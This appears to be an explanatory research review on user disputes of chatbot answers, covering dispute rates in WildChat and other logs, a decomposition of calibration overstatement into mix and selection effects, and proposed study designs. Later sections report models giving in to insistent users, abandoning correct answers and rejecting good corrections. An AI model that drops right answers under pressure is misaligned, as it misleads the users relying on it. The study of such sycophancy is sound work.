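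The study gives no challenge rates by topic either. The closest result covers conversations with at least five qualifying replies. Biswas and Lin selected the 10% of these in which checking and challenging made up the largest share of qualifying replies, more than about 70%. Such conversations were 14.0% of those about technical help, 12.4% of those seeking information and 5.2% of those about writing. This fits the idea that people dispute what they can test, since they can run code to see whether it works, while a draft letter is rarely right or wrong.

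But these topics are too broad to test the hypothesis. "Seeking information" covers questions about both the capital of France and the winner of an obscure award. Topic, type of request and position in the conversation together predicted users' reactions only slightly better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.59.

In WildChat, users checked or challenged 34.8% of the qualifying answers from a November 2024 version of GPT-4o and 20.1% of those from a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, a weaker model. If errors were the main cause of these checks and challenges, GPT-4o should have had the lower rate. The two models may have had different users and tasks, so the comparison doesn't show that better answers attract more objections, but it is a reason not to treat the dispute rate as a measure of the error rate.

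Users may be more likely to dispute a wrong answer when it sounds certain, but the evidence is mixed. In conversations about technical help, the ratio of challenges to acceptances was lower for answers that expressed uncertainty than for other answers (0.86 times as high). In conversations where users sought information, it was slightly higher (1.08 times as high).

Refusals had a much larger effect, nearly tripling the ratio of challenges to acceptances in conversations where users sought information. Users may therefore object when a model declines a question about recent news, even though it has made no false claim. But refusals were under 1% of the qualifying answers in the study, so they can't explain many of the disputes.

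### Do users dispute wrong answers more than right ones?

If users dispute wrong answers much more often than right ones, disputes should concentrate where models make the most errors. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence, using WildChat conversations in which a user stated a position and the assistant clearly contradicted or endorsed it. Language models labelled the assistant's stance, whether that stance was correct, and whether the user's next message pushed back.

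Users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of contradictions and 8.2% of endorsements. Whether the assistant was right made less difference.

| Assistant's reply | Pushback if judged correct | Pushback if judged incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted the user | 19.3% | 23.8% |
| Endorsed the user's position | 7.2% | 12.2% |

A second model judged 144 of the contradictions, and its labels gave a larger gap. Users pushed back after 14% of the correct ones and 27% of the incorrect ones. The true difference for contradictions could be anywhere from about −2 to 11 percentage points under the first judge's labels and from about 0 to 26 under the second's. The two judges agreed only moderately about which replies were correct. Replies were also often labeled incorrect because an objection or refusal was unwarranted, not because a fact was wrong.

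These rates allow a rough estimate of how much errors alone would concentrate disputes on the three kinds of question. Suppose these kinds account for a fifth of all answers, and the model is wrong on half of those answers and a tenth of the rest. If users dispute wrong and right answers at the first judge's rates for contradictions, whatever the kind of question, the three kinds make up 21.4% of disputes, or 25% at the second judge's rates. Both figures are above the three kinds' 20% share of answers, so the hypothesis would be true, but the effect would be small. It would be larger only if users noticed errors more easily on these questions than on others. Rare facts are also difficult to check, which could cancel the effect entirely.

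Huang chose unusually clear contradictions, which raises the pushback rate. In a random sample of 50 contradictions, users pushed back after only 8–10%. Pushback here includes expressions of doubt, such as "are you sure?", as well as disputes. All of these users had already taken a position, so the study doesn't cover people with no position to defend, such as someone asking an open question about an obscure award.

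A different approach is to give people questions with known answers. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had paid participants discuss 396 questions from MMLU with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B and then submit their own answers. Participants who first answered alone corrected 54% of their wrong answers with the model's help and changed 10% of their right ones to wrong ones.

On questions that GPT-4o always got right when tested alone, participants submitted a wrong answer in more than 300 conversations, and in 36% of these GPT-4o had told them the right answer. They may have trusted their own judgement more or made little effort. Some participants also submitted the right answer to questions that the models almost always got wrong alone, and in about half of these conversations the model had never given that answer.

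People can therefore reject an answer without saying so, and a log would record most of these cases as accepted answers or as conversations that ended. Chang and colleagues did not count the messages that disputed an answer, but they released the conversations, so other researchers could count them and estimate s and f for ordinary questions. The dataset can't provide those rates for rare or recent facts, since its questions cover mathematics, physics and moral reasoning.

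### Do disputes fall on specialist or recent questions?

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, come closest to comparing the questions themselves. They studied negative feedback in WildChat and in LMSYS, a collection of conversations from a website where people compare chatbots. Negative feedback is a broader category than disputes, because it includes rephrasing the request and asking for missing information as well as saying that an answer is wrong, with or without a correction.

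They used GPT-4o mini to find prompts whose answers drew negative feedback, and compared 1,000 of these from each collection with 1,000 random prompts. They scored every prompt on seven qualities, including whether it called for specialist ("domain") knowledge.

| Average score | LMSYS, random | LMSYS, negative feedback | WildChat, random | WildChat, negative feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
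| Complexity | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Specificity | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Prompts that drew negative feedback had lower domain-knowledge scores than other prompts in LMSYS and about the same scores in WildChat, which suggests that users don't complain mainly about answers to specialist questions. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis that they mainly dispute answers about rare facts, because a question can need specialist knowledge without being about a rare fact. The method for finding feedback was also inaccurate. When Liu and colleagues tested it on 109 conversations that they had labelled by hand, only 30% of the messages it marked as negative feedback really were, and that many mistakes would hide much of any difference between the prompts.

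O'Brien and colleagues used language models to screen 11,429 WildChat conversations involving Python code for requests that depended on recent information, then read the flagged conversations. In six, the user asked for something like "the latest openai api" as if the model's knowledge were current. Two of these users then had trouble with the code, and one of them worked out that the library version was outdated.

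The count of six post-cutoff questions is certainly too low, because the screening could miss cases and the researchers counted only requests whose wording assumed current knowledge. A request for help with a library can lack such wording and still depend on recent information if the library has changed since the cutoff. The study did not compare how often users disputed answers to post-cutoff questions and to other questions.

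No published study seems to have labelled both user disputes and whether the question was unfamiliar, rare or post-cutoff. O'Brien and colleagues labelled one form of post-cutoff request, and Biswas and Lin labelled disputes. The other studies of real conversations do not appear to record whether a question had any of these properties.

### Why scripted and simulated users can't settle it

Experiments on how models respond to disagreement usually use scripted challenges. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) sent 14 models challenges such as "That's completely false", regardless of what the models had first answered. About 96% of the initial answers to factual questions were correct, so nearly all the factual answers challenged were right. Because the researchers chose what to challenge, the experiment shows how models react to a challenge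 but not which answers users dispute.

A language model playing the user can choose when to object, but Huang found that the study's main simulator, a GPT model, chose differently from real people. It pushed back after 21% of contradictions judged correct and 49% of those judged incorrect, while real users did so after 19% and 24%. It also argued against the position it was supposed to hold. For example, one real user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and restated the argument after the assistant agreed. The simulator, playing the same person, explained why the argument was wrong.

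Such a simulator would be particularly misleading for testing this hypothesis. It disputes errors it can recognise, but it probably lacks the obscure or recent facts that the assistant gets wrong. It also lacks what a real user knows about their own job or that morning's news. An experiment with simulated users could therefore show few disputes about rare and recent facts simply because both models lacked those facts.

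### How likely is the hypothesis?

The evidence neither confirms nor refutes the hypothesis, and the three kinds of question probably differ.

Frequent disputes are most plausible for post-cutoff questions. Models make many errors on them when they don't search, and people who ask about the news often already know part of it. Such disputes may be becoming less common because assistants now search the web for many of these questions. WildChat's assistant could not search, so outdated answers may be more common in its logs than in conversations with current assistants.

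Whether users dispute an answer to an unfamiliar task probably depends on whether they can test it. A programmer whose unusual code crashes will say so, but someone who receives a flawed proof of an open conjecture may not find the flaw. Users often check and challenge answers in technical conversations, which slightly supports this explanation, but most technical requests are familiar to a model.

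The hypothesis is doubtful for rare facts in general, because the model is often wrong about them but the user can seldom tell. Facts that are obscure to everyone except the user, such as the rules of a small local club, are an important exception.

The overall answer depends on how common each kind of question is, which nobody has measured either. If hard-to-check questions about rare facts greatly outnumber questions about recent events, the three kinds together could be less common among disputed answers than among all answers. A small effect in the predicted direction is a reasonable guess, but there isn't enough evidence to assume one when estimating how reliable disputed answers are.

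### A study that would test it

Researchers could test the hypothesis with existing logs by sampling disputed answers and all answers separately, labeling the questions by kind, and comparing how common each kind is in the two samples. The sample of all answers should include those that got no reply, because users often reject an answer by leaving. Taking at most one answer from each user would stop a few argumentative people from dominating the results.

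A language model could find likely disputes, and people could then confirm them. The researchers would also need to read a random sample of the replies that the model did not flag. Huang's judge missed 4 of 20 short messages in which users repeated a request after the assistant had objected. A method that misses short disputes could distort the mix of questions.

Labellers should see the conversation only up to the question, so that neither the answer nor the user's reaction influences them. The sample should include requests that don't look like factual questions. *WildClaims* (2025) gives examples from WildChat in which requests to edit a profile, draft a legal text and write a story set in feudal Japan all led to factual claims that needed checking. Labellers should also judge the whole request, because judging the contested claim in disputed answers but a typical claim in the others would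 bias the comparison.

Each kind of question needs its own rule:

- **Post-cutoff questions.** WildChat records the date and the model version. Labellers can ask whether the right answer on that date depended on anything that happened after the model's cutoff. Because published cutoffs are unreliable, they should use a measured one, as Pęzik and colleagues did, and set aside questions about events in the months around it.
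- **Rare facts.** Labellers can identify the subject and the right answer, and count the Wikipedia articles that mention both, as Ni and colleagues did. The count should come from a copy of Wikipedia made before the model's cutoff, because an obscure person may since have become famous. Facts about the user's private life or workplace need a separate category, since almost no articles mention them but the user can easily check the answer.
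- **Unfamiliar tasks.** No standard measure exists. Two people could independently compare each request with a fixed list of benchmark tasks and mark it as unfamiliar if it resembles none of them. They will probably agree less often than on the other two labels, so the researchers should report this result separately.

The researchers should choose the threshold for "rare" before they see the results, since they could otherwise pick one that produces the effect they expect. They should also record whether the assistant searched the web.

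The sample size needed depends on how common unfamiliar, rare and post-cutoff questions are. If the three kinds together account for 10% of all answers and 15% of disputed ones, about 700 answers in each sample would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If post-cutoff questions alone account for 2% of all answers and 3% of disputed ones, each sample would need about 3,800. WildChat and ShareChat are large enough for that, but they contain few conversations with current models. Developers could run the same comparison on their own recent logs and publish only the totals.

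A second team, also unaware of which answers users had disputed, could mark each answer right or wrong using sources from the date of the conversation. This would give separate estimates of e, s and f for each kind of question. If users disputed few answers about rare facts, the researchers could tell whether the answers were mostly right or the users had missed the errors.

An experiment could measure more directly how often users notice wrong answers. Researchers could ask volunteers for their own questions about their work, their hobbies and recent news, randomly give each question a right or wrong answer, and record which answers the volunteers dispute before telling them the truth. The experiment would be easier to run if researchers supplied the questions, but that would remove the personal knowledge that the case for the hypothesis largely depends on.

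## How far do ordinary calibration results overstate reliability on disputed answers?

Suppose a model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, but on only 60% of those that users then dispute. Its confidence overstates the reliability of the disputed answers by 20 points. In general, the overstatement at confidence c is c minus the accuracy of the disputed answers at that confidence. Nobody seems to have measured this overstatement for a language model, but it divides exactly into two parts, and there is some evidence about how large they might be.

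### The mix effect and the selection effect

Users may dispute answers to some kinds of question more often than others, which changes the mix of questions among disputed answers (the mix effect). Within each kind, they may also dispute wrong answers more often than right ones (the selection effect). The identity below separates the two effects.

Take only the answers to which the model gives confidence c. Let v_g be the share of the disputed answers that are about questions of kind g. Let a_g be the model's accuracy on all its answers to that kind of question, and b_g its accuracy on the disputed ones. Then

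$$c - \sum_g v_g b_g = \underbrace{\Bigl(c - \sum_g v_g a_g\Bigr)}_{\text{mix effect}} + \underbrace{\sum_g v_g\,(a_g - b_g)}_{\text{selection effect}}$$

The mix effect is how overconfident the model would be if users disputed the same mix of questions but picked answers at random within each kind of question. If the model is calibrated on all its answers at confidence c, this effect comes entirely from the change in the mix; otherwise, it also includes the model's ordinary overconfidence. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was 82% accurate, so it would already be overconfident by about 16 points before any user objected.

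The selection effect is how much less accurate disputed answers are than other answers to the same kind of question. Even a model calibrated on every kind of question can have a large selection effect, because it gives its confidence before the user objects, and the user may have information that the model lacks.

A fairer standard would therefore apply to the model's confidence after the objection. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) defines a formal version called *conversation calibration*. It requires an agent's predictions in each round to be calibrated for each value of the other party's prediction in the previous round.

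### The familiar/unfamiliar example, extended

In the earlier example, a model gives every answer 80% confidence and is right on 90% of familiar questions and 50% of unfamiliar ones. Unfamiliar questions are a quarter of the total, so the model is calibrated overall. Suppose that answers to unfamiliar questions make up half of the disputed answers. If users dispute answers at random within each kind, accuracy on disputed answers is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%, and the mix effect is 10 points.

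Next, suppose that users dispute wrong answers r times as often as right ones. The accuracy of disputed answers to questions of kind g is then

$$b_g = \frac{a_g}{a_g + r\,(1 - a_g)}$$

Suppose users dispute 10% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, so that r = 3. Of 100 familiar answers, they dispute 9 of the 90 right ones and 3 of the 10 wrong ones, so 9 of the 12 disputed answers are right (75%). Of 100 unfamiliar answers, they dispute 5 of the 50 right ones and 15 of the 50 wrong ones, so 5 of the 20 disputed answers are right (25%). If half the disputed answers are familiar and half are unfamiliar, 50% are right overall. Within each kind, the share of disputed answers that are right depends only on the ratio between the two dispute rates, so the mix can stay at half and half if users are generally quicker to dispute unfamiliar answers.

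| Wrong answers disputed, compared with right ones | Familiar | Unfamiliar | All disputed answers | Mix effect (points) | Selection effect (points) | Overstatement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 90% | 50% | 70% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1.23 times as often | 88% | 45% | 66% | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| 1.93 times as often | 82% | 34% | 58% | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| 3 times as often | 75% | 25% | 50% | 10 | 20 | 30 |

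Only the ratios 1.23 and 1.93 come from data. They measure how much more often real users in Huang's study pushed back when they were wrongly contradicted than when they were rightly contradicted, with one ratio for each of two judges' labels. The accuracies, the mix and the ratio of 3 are invented. The pushback ratio could be quite different for users who, unlike Huang's, had no position to defend.

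Ordinary calibration results can greatly overstate reliability on disputed answers even if users do not mostly dispute answers to unfamiliar, rare and post-cutoff questions. If unfamiliar questions still account for a quarter of the disputed answers, the mix effect is zero, but accuracy falls to 70% at a ratio of 1.93 and to 62.5% at a ratio of 3.

The overstatement can also disappear or reverse. If users disputed right answers twice as often as wrong ones, 81% of the disputed answers would be right with the half-and-half mix and 88% with the original mix. A model that changed its answer because a user disputed it would then usually be making a mistake.

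The two effects are not independent, because users who notice errors also change the mix of questions among disputed answers. If users dispute 10% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones for every kind of question, unfamiliar questions rise from 25% of all answers to 36% of disputed ones. Together, the two effects then divide the odds that an answer is right by r, which is 3 in this example. Confidence of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and dividing by 3 gives 1.33 to 1, or 57%. The two measured ratios give 76% and 67%, an overstatement of 4 or 13 points.

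The split also depends on how finely researchers divide the questions. If users mainly dispute answers to the hardest familiar questions, the resulting loss of accuracy appears in the table as selection. Dividing familiar questions into easy and hard would shift some of that loss to the mix effect without changing the total.

### Are disputed answers usually wrong?

No published study appears to report how accurate or well calibrated a language model is on answers that users disputed of their own accord. Biswas and Lin, who labelled challenges in the largest set of conversations, note that a transcript does not show whether an objection is correct.

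A rough calculation from Huang's pushback rates suggests that, under the first judge's labels, about 73% of all contradictions were correct, compared with 69% of those that users disputed. The second judge marked 80 of 144 contradictions as correct (56%), but only about 11 of the 28 disputed ones (39%). The estimated share of correct contradictions therefore depends more on the judge than on whether users disputed them. These figures can't show whether calibration results overstate reliability, because Huang did not record the assistant's confidence.

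Chang and colleagues' ChatBench conversations, whose questions have known answers, could provide a better estimate. Participants rated their confidence before each question, so researchers could test whether objections from confident users are more often right. Chang and colleagues found that users corrected mistakes especially often with the weaker of the two models. If users mostly catch obvious errors, the selection effect could shrink as models improve and their remaining errors become harder to spot.

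*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* provides a clearer case of people overruling a machine, though it tested an image classifier instead of a language model. Clinicians diagnosed ear conditions from images, then saw the AI's diagnosis and could change their own. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 cases. They accepted the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these, and it was right 96% of the time. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in only 33.

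Clinicians who overruled the AI were therefore usually wrong, but their objections were still informative. The AI must have been wrong in at least those 33 cases, so it was right on at most 68% of the diagnoses that clinicians rejected, compared with 96% of those they accepted. It also follows that clinicians were at least four times as likely to reject a wrong diagnosis as a right one. Disputed answers can thus be mostly right and still be much less reliable than undisputed ones.

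How strongly an objection suggests that an answer is wrong depends on who objects. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes an expert on Italian comics who kept testing a model until it invented something, and another user who dismissed accurate answers about the safety of COVID vaccines as propaganda. An average ratio of 1.23 or 1.93 would be too low for the expert and too high for the other user.

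Only one of these comparisons measures calibration, and it concerns disagreement between people marking educational assessments. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), three trained annotators made each of 2,100 scoring decisions. The study compared the models' confidence when all three annotators agreed with the models' confidence when the annotators split two to one.

| Model | ECE, annotators agreed | ECE, annotators split | AUROC, agreed | AUROC, split |
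|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 0.051 | 0.209 | 0.876 | 0.620 |
| GPT Nano | 0.094 | 0.180 | 0.778 | 0.595 |
| Gemini Lite | 0.066 | 0.374 | 0.720 | 0.512 |

Calibration was two to six times worse on decisions that split the annotators. But the study counted the majority's decision as correct, and when even trained annotators disagree, the majority may be wrong. Some of the apparent miscalibration could therefore come from incorrect labels. The same problem would affect disputed answers if many of them are about questions with no settled answer.

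### Measuring the overstatement

Researchers can estimate the mix effect without checking whether any disputed answers are correct. They label the disputed questions by kind, multiply each kind's share by the model's accuracy on that kind, and add the results. They can take the accuracy figures from an ordinary test if its questions resemble those that users ask. To estimate the selection effect, they have to check whether the answers in a sample of disputes are correct.

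To measure this, researchers could extend the log study proposed earlier by having experts mark separate samples of disputed and undisputed answers without knowing which is which. The researchers would also need the model's confidence at the time of each answer to compare accuracy at equal confidence. Users may dispute low-confidence answers more often, and without that comparison the resulting gap in accuracy would look like a selection effect.

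Since disputes are uncommon, the samples would contain a much larger share of disputed answers than the full log does. Reweighting corrects for this. Suppose a log has 10,000 answers with 80% confidence, of which users disputed 1,300, and experts mark 300 disputed answers and 300 undisputed ones. If 67% of the disputed answers and 82% of the others are right, overall accuracy is

$$0.13 \times 67\% + 0.87 \times 82\% \approx 80\%$$

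The model is calibrated on the whole log, but its confidence overstates the reliability of disputed answers by 13 points.

Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, used this design at a virtual clinic. The clinic's AI, which was not a language model, recommended a diagnosis and treatment. A physician, who may not have looked at the recommendation, then made the decision. The two disagreed in 199 of 461 visits. Expert physicians rated all 199, plus 85 of the 262 visits in which the two agreed, and each of those 85 was weighted by 3.08 (262/85) to represent all 262. Over all visits, the experts rated the AI's recommendation higher 21% of the time and the physician's higher 11% of the time, so disagreement with a professional was not a sign that the AI was wrong.

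A study of disputed answers should avoid three weaknesses of this one. The experts knew which recommendation came from the AI. The system withheld its recommendations in 133 visits because its confidence was too low, so the results do not cover its least certain cases. K Health, which developed the AI, paid for the study, and its employees took part in the marking.

Experts also need sources that were current when the model answered. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical rules, at first marked 19 of 28 models wrong on a question about preventing rheumatic fever. Those models had given the current rule, but the answer key came from a 2017 review that a 2020 guideline had replaced. Experts who mark disputed answers using old sources could side with users who remember an outdated rule.

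The number of answers needed follows from a standard formula, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) adapts to language models. For two separate samples of answers marked right or wrong, with true accuracies p₁ and p₂, the number in each sample is about

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The constants give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If 80% of undisputed answers and 70% of disputed ones are right, n is about 290 for each sample, or 580 answers in total. If the experts mark a random 10% of answers wrongly, the measured gap shrinks to 8 points and each sample needs about 510 answers.

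These numbers are for a single confidence level. Measuring the selection effect separately for familiar, rare and recent questions would take about 290 pairs of marked answers for each type.

Marking the answers is harder than finding them. If users dispute about 13% of the answers they reply to, and a tenth of answers have about 80% confidence, a log of roughly 22,000 answers would contain 290 suitable disputes. Zeltzer and colleagues' experts spent about 20 minutes on each case. At that rate, having two experts mark each of 580 answers would take nearly 400 hours, though many factual questions would be quicker. Disputed answers would probably take longest, since a third expert was needed for 114 of the 199 disagreements but only 2 of the 85 agreements.

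Existing public logs don't contain the model's confidence, which is the main obstacle to using them. Researchers can recompute it for an open model, but usually can't for a closed model that its developer has withdrawn. Developers could record it for their current models.

### Holding or revising an answer in the meantime

Until someone measures the selection effect, a developer can roughly correct a model's benchmark accuracy for disputed answers by dividing the odds of being right by a plausible ratio. At a ratio of 1.93, a 95% chance of being right falls to 91% after a dispute, and a 60% chance falls to 44%. A bare objection is therefore a good reason to check a doubtful answer, but not to abandon a well-supported one. The starting figure should be the model's accuracy on that kind of question, rather than its confidence. In the example, an unfamiliar answer given with 80% confidence has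 only a 50% chance of being right, which falls to 34% after a dispute.

Whether it helps for a model to reconsider depends on what it does when challenged. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" to every answer from four small open models, right or wrong. Let A be the accuracy before the challenge, u the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and k the share of right answers that it abandons. The change in accuracy is

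$$(1 - A)\,u - A\,k$$

so reconsidering helps only if A is below u/(u + k). For OLMo-2 7B on ARC-Challenge, that threshold was 74%. Its accuracy was 77%, and challenging every answer cost it 1.2 points, though a loss that small could be due to chance.

Real users don't challenge every answer, so A should be the accuracy of disputed answers before reconsideration. If users disputed OLMo's wrong answers 1.93 times as often as its right ones, A would be 63%, and reconsidering would raise its accuracy on disputed answers by about 6 points. This assumes that OLMo would correct wrong answers and abandon right ones at the same rates as in the test. A test that challenges answers at random can therefore make reconsidering look harmful when it would help in real use.

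Models respond better to a challenge when they have room to reason first. When Lee limited Qwen3-4B's reply to 96 tokens, it corrected 12% of its wrong answers on MMLU and abandoned 8% of its right ones. With up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% and abandoned 14%. But some models are more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a Llama model switched to a wrong answer in 43% of challenges to its right answers and reached the right answer in 14% of challenges to its wrong ones.

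The table applies these rates to 1,000 disputed answers of which 580 are right, as in the example with a ratio of 1.93.

| Response to a dispute | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never change the answer | 0 | 0 | 580 |
| Qwen3-4B, short reply | 49 | 52 | 583 |
| Qwen3-4B, long reply | 79 | 181 | 682 |
| Llama | 250 | 59 | 389 |

A model that always gave way to users would abandon all 580 right answers, and it would correct all 420 wrong ones only if every user who disputed them knew the right answer.

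*Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) tested 60 models in scenes where a user begs, flatters or insists, and found that newer models tended to give in less. Models still differ widely in how often they give in. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026), a student insists that correct engineering work is wrong, citing friends, a professor and the textbook's answer key. Thirteen models rejected the work in 1.6% to 50% of the problems they had solved correctly themselves.

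When a user disputes an answer that could have changed since the training cutoff, the model should search before repeating it. In a July 2026 experiment with ten models, *AusClinBench* found that live search raised accuracy on clinical rules to between 84% and 95%, including on questions where the easiest answer to find online was outdated or foreign. Searching only after a dispute also requires far fewer searches than searching on every question, because disputes are a small share of replies.

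In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), an insistent user lowered two models' accuracy by 33 and 13 points, even though both had complete evidence for the right answer. Of 468 questions that one of them, gpt-oss, had answered correctly without pressure, it no longer answered 67 correctly under pressure. It declined to answer 34, adopted the user's answer on 19, gave another wrong answer on 12 and gave no single answer on 2. A developer who counts only how often a model adopts the user's answer would miss 48 of these failures.

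If the dispute is about code, the model can run the code. If it is about the user's own workplace or club, the user is probably the better source. If it is about an obscure fact that neither can check, the model can keep its answer, give a confidence level and name a source that would settle the question.

A model asked to reassess its own answer can be biased towards it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models assigned almost no confidence to a group of wrong answers when the user offered them, but up to 60% when the same answers appeared as the models' own. A developer could reduce this bias by presenting the user's answer and the model's in a new conversation, without saying who gave which.

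Training a model to resist users can go too far. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, showed models a suggested answer that conflicted with their own. On half the questions, the model had been wrong and the suggestion was right. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from users and 27% of those from sources described as reliable, such as an expert or a textbook. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Prompts that told models not to defer to users also made them less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. A developer who tests only whether a model keeps its right answers would prefer Opus 5 and not notice how many good corrections it rejects.
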